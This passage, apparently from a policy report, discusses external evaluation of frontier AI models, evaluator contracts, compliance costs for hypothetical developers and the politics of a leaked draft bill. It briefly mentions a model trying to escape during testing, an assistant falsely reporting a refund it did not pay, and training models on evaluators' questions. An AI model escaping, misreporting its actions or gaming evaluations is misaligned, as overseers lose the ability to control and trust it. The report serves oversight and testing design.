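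*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* sets a standard that none of these agreements fully meets, based on public information. Evaluators would have the same access as employees who do similar work, and the company would have to explain each refusal of access. The evaluators would work continuously and publish a detailed report at least every quarter. The company could redact only narrowly defined sensitive information, and the evaluators would state whether the redactions affected their conclusions.

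### Should outside evaluation be compulsory?

In 2025, industry submissions argued that governments shouldn't require outside evaluation yet, because the science was too immature and there were too few qualified assessors. A mandate could then force companies to pay for unreliable tests or wait for one of the few qualified assessors.

Outside evaluators are in short supply. METR, for example, is embedded at Anthropic, is one of OpenAI's four assessors and helped investigate the Hugging Face incident. The White House accord's deadline for hiring auditors will add to the demand. But a rule can allow for a shortage, as the Code does by exempting companies that search for an evaluator and fail to find one. Firms will also have little reason to train evaluators if nobody has to hire them.

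The argument about immature science is weaker. Tests that are too unreliable for an outsider to confirm are also too unreliable for a company to base a release on. An outsider can also be useful without a perfect method, since one person at Anthropic found previously unknown vulnerabilities in three weeks.

Brundage and colleagues propose starting with the best current practice and raising standards from there. They want auditors to be accredited and supervised by a body modelled on the one that oversees accounting firms in the United States. They also warn that audits could become a box-ticking exercise. Some of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo Research, Transluce or the commercial testing company UL Solutions, all of which could gain work from such a system. This is a reason to examine the proposal closely, though the people who know most about evaluation will often work in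 the field.

Requiring the few largest developers to get outside confirmation of their internal results, with an exemption when there is a real shortage of qualified evaluators, seems reasonable now. If the requirement covered hundreds of companies at once, most of them would probably end up paying for documents without getting a meaningful check.

The White House accord doesn't define its main term, "auditor". Critics are right to complain about this, although some of them sell audits and would benefit from a definition that favoured firms like theirs. Anthropic describes the pledge as one to partner with independent external "auditors or evaluators". That might cover both an accounting firm that checks whether a company holds the right meetings and a laboratory that tests the company's models for six weeks. OpenAI presents its pilot as fulfilling the accord, which Mowshowitz finds plausible.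 A company that wants its auditor's report to count elsewhere should use the Code's stricter definition of independence.

### What a company can arrange now

Dunmore's full assessment of D4 starts in week 16. A public call for evaluators takes four weeks, and Dunmore allows another eight for security checks and negotiation, so it would have to start looking by week 4. It starts looking before training begins, because a promising candidate may already have a contract with someone else.

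The contract begins with the question the evaluators have to answer. It identifies the exact version of D4 by its digital fingerprint, lists the access the evaluators will get and guarantees them 20 business days. Dunmore pays a fixed fee whatever they find. If Dunmore refuses a request for access, it must give its reasons in writing, and the evaluators can appeal to the board's risk committee. Dunmore also promises not to sue them for testing in good faith.

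The contract should cover incidents too, since a company has little time to negotiate during one. In July, METR published a guide to the questions an outside investigation should answer and the access it might need. Dunmore agrees in advance to let investigators rerun the model and read the infrastructure logs, which METR and Redwood couldn't do at OpenAI.

Dunmore can give evaluators **secure access** without handing over the weights. The evaluators work in a room at Dunmore on the company's computers. Their accounts expire automatically, give access only to the systems they need and record what they do. One Dunmore employee is their contact, so they don't have to interrupt the whole research team. Before any cyber test, both sides check that the sandbox is isolated and write down who is responsible for that, to avoid the kind of misunderstanding that led to Anthropic's incidents.

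**Data handling** has to protect both sides. The evaluators can't share Dunmore's secrets with its competitors, and any evaluator who leaves to join one must first wait an agreed period. Dunmore mustn't learn the evaluators' private questions, or it could train D4 to answer them. The Code therefore forbids companies from storing or analysing the inputs and outputs of outside tests without the evaluators' express permission. Dunmore still needs live monitoring in case D4 tries to escape, so the evaluators give written permission for that purpose only, and the records go into a store that the training team can't open.

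**Publication terms** are easiest to agree before anyone knows the results. Dunmore gets the draft two weeks early to correct factual errors. It can redact trade secrets, personal data and details that would help an attacker, but it can't remove a conclusion. The evaluators mark every redaction and say whether it matters. If they find a weakness that Dunmore has to fix, Dunmore can delay publication for up to 30 business days, the Code's normal limit for researchers who test models after release. The risk committee gets the full version immediately, and Dunmore publishes a list of the recommendations it will follow.

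A company that modifies or uses someone else's model can do much of this on a smaller scale. The bank with the fraud detector could pay an independent statistician to repeat its test on a few hundred new transactions. It could also ask its supplier for any outside evaluation of the original model and check which version the evaluators tested and what they weren't allowed to see.

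## What is worth building before the rules are settled?

Dunmore had most of its testing process in place before it trained D4. Marlow, another hypothetical developer, has almost none. It employs 120 people, and its largest model took 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. In nine months it plans to start training a model with 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which will bring the company under the EU's strictest duties for the first time. American and British rules may follow. Marlow can't afford to build the whole testing process at once, so it has to decide what is worth building now.

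### When building early pays

Suppose Marlow is considering a component that costs *C*. A future rule will require it with probability *p*, and if Marlow isn't ready, late launches will cost it *L*. Building now costs *C* whatever happens. Waiting costs *C* + *L* if the rule arrives and nothing if it doesn't. On average, building now is cheaper when:

p > C / (C + L)

A secure test environment would cost Marlow $1.5 million and take five months to build. If Marlow waited and a new rule gave three months' notice, a launch would slip by two months, which would cost $3 million on top of the $1.5 million. Marlow should therefore build the environment now if it puts the chance of such a rule above one in three (1.5 / 4.5). An application for a release licence takes only a month to write, so with a year's notice Marlow would lose nothing by waiting (*L* is zero) and should write it only when it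 has to.

The formula leaves out the harm that testing can prevent, so it understates the case for anything that makes Marlow's models or its tests safer.

What is worth building now depends largely on how much notice the rules give. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would give large developers a year to hire an auditor. In its June framework for governments, Anthropic (2026) suggested six months for hiring an outside evaluator. The companies in the White House accord had about four weeks between the published timetable and the 31 December deadline for hiring theirs. Marlow would need more than four weeks just to recruit a testing team.

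Waiting does the most harm when a company needs something it can't get later, however much it spends, such as the comparison group in a human uplift study.

A component is also more likely to be needed when many proposals share it. Ziosi expects many governments to want either assurance about safety testing before release or reports of serious incidents, even if they don't copy California's approach. Marlow is already certain to need some of these components, because the EU's duties will apply to its next model.

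### The case for waiting

Cost is the best reason to wait, especially for a small company. Marlow expects to spend $4.7 million in the first year: $2.1 million on six testers, $1.5 million on the test environment, $600,000 on computing and $500,000 on outside evaluators. If its chips rent for $2 an hour and each does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, training the new model will cost about $17 million, so testing would add 28%. The same budget would add less than 6% to the $83 million that Dunmore would pay for D4 at those prices. This difference is a good argument for exempting small developers from some duties, as California does.

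Simpler systems cost much less. In a 2021 study for the European Commission, the think tank CEPS estimated that a company starting from nothing would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set up a quality-management system for high-risk AI such as recruitment software, plus about €71,000 a year.

Some early work will also go out of date, as carmakers found. In 2015, American regulators revealed that Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that detected the official laboratory test and fully turned on the pollution controls only during it. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University had helped expose the problem by measuring emissions from cars as they drove on the road. In 2017, Europe replaced its old laboratory test and added road tests. Work aimed at the old test became much less useful, but engineers who could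 measure real emissions became more useful. Similarly, Marlow should spend more on people who can write tests than on any one test.

Marlow could also prepare for the wrong rule. New York amended its RAISE Act three months after the governor signed it. In June, the leading draft in Congress would have overridden state laws on AI development, but by December none of the three serious bills would override stronger state laws. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) writes for the libertarian Cato Institute that the new Congress wants heavier regulation but needs to get it past a president who prefers light regulation. The Carnegie Endowment found that, with past technologies, federal regulation was most likely when companies feared a growing number of state rules more than a single federal one. That fits the present situation fairly well, but Marlow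 can't use it to predict which text will pass.

A company can also build a process that produces paperwork without finding danger. Drawing on a career in technology risk, Marks (2026) warns in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist* that organisations can become very good at showing they completed an assessment without showing they assessed the right risk.

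In 2011, American supervisors told banks to keep a list of their financial models and have someone other than the builder test each one. In early 2012, JPMorgan Chase's review group approved a new way of measuring the risk in a portfolio of credit derivatives, even though the calculation relied on staff copying figures between spreadsheets. One formula divided by a sum where it should have used an average. The new model roughly halved the portfolio's reported risk, and the portfolio lost more than $6 billion that year. Marlow's reviewers therefore need enough time and authority to reject what they review.

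The last objection is that records could end up in court. A tester's note that a safeguard looks weak would help anyone suing Marlow after an attack, and following the rules may not protect the company. Anthropic's framework says that compliance with a federal regime shouldn't give a company immunity from state-law claims. But destroying records is worse. Volkswagen employees deleted documents as investigators got closer, and in 2017 the company pleaded guilty to obstruction of justice as well as fraud. Marlow also can't avoid keeping records, because the EU requires it to keep the main documents for ten years. It can ask its lawyers for advice in separate documents, and tell testers to record what they saw instead of guessing at legal consequences. Managers should answer every warning, because the most damaging record would be a clear warning that no manager answered.

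### Marlow's plan

Marlow lists the main parts of a testing process and asks whether each would be useful if the rules required developers to follow plans they write themselves, meet government standards, or get approval before release.

| Component | Own-plan rules | Government standards | Approval before release | Time to build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baselines from current models | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1 month |
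| Records of tests and decisions | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1 month |
| Incident log and reporting plan | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1 month |
| Stop authority and a route to the board | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1 month |
| Risk scenarios | Yes | Yes | Yes | 2 months |
| People who can write and run new tests | Yes | Yes | Yes | 5 months |
| Secure test environment | Yes | Yes | Yes | 5 months |
| Outside evaluators | Partly; some laws only require disclosure | Yes | Partly; government may do the testing | 3 months |
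| Risk tiers | Yes | Partly; government may set its own | Partly | 2 months |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Partly | Partly | 2 months |
| Particular benchmarks | Partly | Partly; government may choose others | Partly | 1 month |
| Licence application | No | No | Yes | 1 month |

The first seven components are useful no matter who makes the final judgement about a model, so Marlow builds them first. It also needs tiers and a framework because it plans to sign the EU's Code. It keeps both short until it has learned from a first round of tests, and it can leave the licence application for later.

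Marlow first saves what it would lose by waiting, such as transcripts that its systems delete after 60 days. It also immediately starts the slowest jobs, hiring and building the test environment, which take five months each. Cyber tests have to wait until the environment is secure. In the meantime, the company follows the French advice that AISI summarised and uses light tests to find out where deeper ones are worth the money.

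| Deadline | Work |
|---|---|
| Day 30 | Put one executive in charge and name the people who can stop a test. Save the current model, its settings and its transcripts. Run written benchmarks that need no tools. Write a one-page incident plan. Start hiring and designing the test environment |
| Day 90 | Write scenarios for the four main risks and set provisional tiers. Repeat the written benchmarks with better elicitation. Start looking for outside evaluators. Rehearse an incident report |
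| Day 180 | Check the isolation, then run cyber and loss-of-control tests on the current model. Rehearse a full release decision, including a model report and a dissent. Have outsiders repeat one important result. Finish a draft of the safety framework |

The rehearsal uses a model that Marlow already sells, so a muddled report or a late decision won't delay a launch. It also gives Marlow a full set of baselines. Marlow then has three months before the new training run, which is enough time to fix some of what went wrong.

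If money runs short, Marlow should test fewer risks properly instead of testing all four badly. It could start with cyber offence, where its model is closest to a tier, and use only cheap comparisons for the rest. It shouldn't save money on the test environment, since a model tested in a cheap one could end up attacking somebody else's computers.

### What should stay flexible

Even NIST's outline for a proposed international standard on testing AI doesn't prescribe methods, which NIST says are changing too fast. In its framework, Anthropic starts with a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP but suggests that one based on capabilities may make sense later. It also expects the list of covered risks to change, and wants an agency to review at least once a year which developers the rules cover.

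Marlow therefore keeps the names of its benchmarks, the numbers for its tiers and its report templates in separate dated documents. Its framework states the purpose of each. If a regulator later demands a different benchmark, Marlow can replace one document and keep the rest of the process.

Some parts of a testing program should change as little as possible. Marlow runs a small set of old tests on every model, even after the tests become too easy, to compare models over several years. It also keeps its records in the same format. Like Dunmore, it doesn't relax a tier during an assessment.

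### Companies that modify a model

A company that retrains somebody else's model first needs to know whether the law now treats it as a provider. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the EU usually does so if the retraining used more than a third of the computing power that the original training took. If the company can't find out or estimate that original figure, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. For a model with systemic risk, the threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP, so a third is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

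Suppose a bank takes an open model with 100 billion parameters, which its developer trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and trains it on a billion tokens of payment records to detect fraud. The usual formula gives:

6 × 10¹¹ parameters × 10⁹ tokens → 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP

(The first figure is the formula's factor of six times the 100 billion parameters.) That is 0.002% of the original training compute. The bank would have to train the model on about 17 trillion tokens to cross the threshold, so it will not become a provider by accident.

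The test is easy to apply but a poor guide to risk. Removing an output filter, for example, can make a model riskier without any training. The bank should record its calculation for the regulator, then test the model in proportion to the risk the change creates.

It also has to decide how much of the developer's published report still holds:

| Finding in the developer's report | After a company modifies the model | If a company only uses it |
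|---|---|---|
| Dangerous abilities | A starting point; repeat the most relevant tests | Usually reliable for the same version and tools |
| Strength of safeguards | Test again | Reliable only if the same safeguards are switched on |
| Accuracy on benchmarks | Test again | A weak guide to accuracy in the company's own work |

Marks suggests four questions that managers can ask about any evaluation without being data scientists: what the testers were trying to find out, why they chose those measures, what assumptions affected the results, and what they didn't test. A supplier that can't answer them hasn't given its customer much evidence.

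### Testing a whole system in its setting

The same bank buys a ready-made assistant for its call centre. Customers deal with a **system** rather than the model alone. The system includes the model and its instructions, filters, company documents and tools. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) explains why this changes the risk. A general model may get a historical date wrong, whereas a customer-service system may invent a refund policy. If the system can also issue refunds, it may pay the wrong one or falsely report that it has paid one.

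AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* describes a Singapore pilot that matched 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The foundation's *Testing Real-World Generative AI systems* (2025) reports that participants rarely used ready-made benchmarks except to check for harmful content in public-facing systems. Most built test questions for their own purpose, and many added red-teaming or simulations. The pilot is good evidence of what practitioners found useful, but it didn't measure how many failures each method would have caught. Companies without a testing partner can start from the voluntary guidelines in the *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* from IMDA, Singapore's media and technology regulator.

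The bank uses a NIST draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (AI 200-2, 2026), for its overall plan. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. NIST published the draft in August and took comments until 6 October. It gives organisations a four-stage method for designing their own tests, rather than a list of tests that every system must pass.

**Articulate and organise.** The bank states that it needs to know whether the assistant can settle fee disputes without misleading customers or paying out money wrongly.

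The bank lists six kinds of dispute, three kinds of customer, and two kinds of intention (honest and dishonest). It writes ten cases for each of the 36 combinations, based on real calls with the personal details removed. It then sets up a copy of the assistant with the same tools, memory and filters, connected to invented accounts so that no test can move real money.

The testers try one case from each combination and fix the obvious faults before they run all 360. They check both the result and how the assistant reached it. A simple program compares each refund with the bank's rules, and a language model judges whether the explanation was clear. Staff check a sample of the program's and the model's verdicts. The testers look for refunds in the account records, because the assistant's statement that it paid one isn't proof.

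**Synthesise and interrogate.** The bank decides what the results mean. Singapore AISI suggests two ways to set a pass mark when no official one exists. If a type of failure is unacceptable however rarely it occurs, the company fixes the system and retests until no such failures remain. For other failures, it compares the system with an earlier version, a similar product or human staff. The bank treats any refund to the wrong account as unacceptable, and sets a standard for other failures by giving its own call-centre workers the same cases.

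Suppose the assistant never pays the wrong account in 360 cases. If the cases are independent, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.8% (3/360), or about 17 wrong payments a month at 2,000 refunds a month. Because a perfect score alone doesn't justify removing the human check on all refunds, the bank lets the assistant pay refunds of up to £50 and requires a person to approve larger ones.

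The bank's timetable is lighter than Marlow's:

| Deadline | For the fraud detector it modifies | For the assistant it only uses |
|---|---|---|
| Day 30 | Save the original model and test it before any more training | Find out which model it runs on and ask the supplier for test results |
| Day 90 | Run the same tests on the modified version | Try the 36 first cases in the copy |
| Day 180 | Automate both sets of tests for future updates | Run all 360 cases, begin monitoring real calls and plan for the supplier withdrawing the model |

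### Do early movers write the rules?

A company with a working testing process has the evidence legislators are looking for. It also gains if the law requires what the company already does, because its rivals then have to catch up.

Amodei hopes that good practice will spread even without a law, through what he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks recruits who join Anthropic because of a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies then take more interest in the practice. Anthropic has also supported laws that require the kind of transparency it practises, including those in California, New York and Illinois.

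Critics suspect this helps the leaders at others' expense. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) reports worries that Anthropic's approach could disadvantage open-source competitors, and cites David Sacks's argument that safeguards may burden smaller companies more. The June framework partly addresses these concerns. It would exempt Marlow because it covers only companies that pass the computing threshold and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development.

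A more serious dispute began on 16 October, when Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could block a model only by persuading a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent catastrophic risk (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). No other agency could suspend a model. The draft would also override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

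*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) called the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Evaluators could certify themselves, and Commerce could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least troublesome audits. A court deciding whether to block a model would have to consider the harm that blocking it might do to its developer and users. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the bill did not require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. Hashim did find improvements on FRONTIER, such as the bill's security provisions.

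*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length a statement defending the draft by Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs. Cimino wrote that congressional offices had wanted to see what the June framework might look like as a bill, that the text left out some things Anthropic wanted, and that the risk thresholds came from California law. He argued that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs safeguards against abuse, but promised to revise the section on state laws. In December, Amodei said that he hadn't read the text, that its language on overriding state law was too broad, and that Anthropic's position hadn't changed.

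The critics are right about the evaluators. Anthropic's own framework warned that companies might shop around for lenient ones. It suggested published standards, ratings and perhaps licences for evaluators. The draft dropped the protections that would have constrained Anthropic most, whether or not anyone intended that. Anthropic has a better case on court review, since the government restricted its Fable 5 model and then lifted the restrictions without explaining either decision. But a court case may take too long when a model is dangerous. The June framework had a reasonable compromise, in which an emergency order takes effect at once and lapses if a court doesn't uphold it.

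Like Anthropic, OpenAI has put its effort into the parts of a law that suit it. The Institute for Security and Technology found that OpenAI's proposal for federal regulation gave far more detail on overriding state law than on measurement methods or threshold definitions.

Influence has limits, though. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposals have had a chilly reception outside Anthropic, and the main bills in Congress now leave stronger state laws in place.

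Legislators still need companies' evidence, because few others have tested frontier models at this scale. They should ask for results, costs and failures, and write the duties themselves. They should also ask companies of Marlow's size, whose costs will be very different from Anthropic's. Marlow can begin by commenting on NIST's draft on uplift studies.
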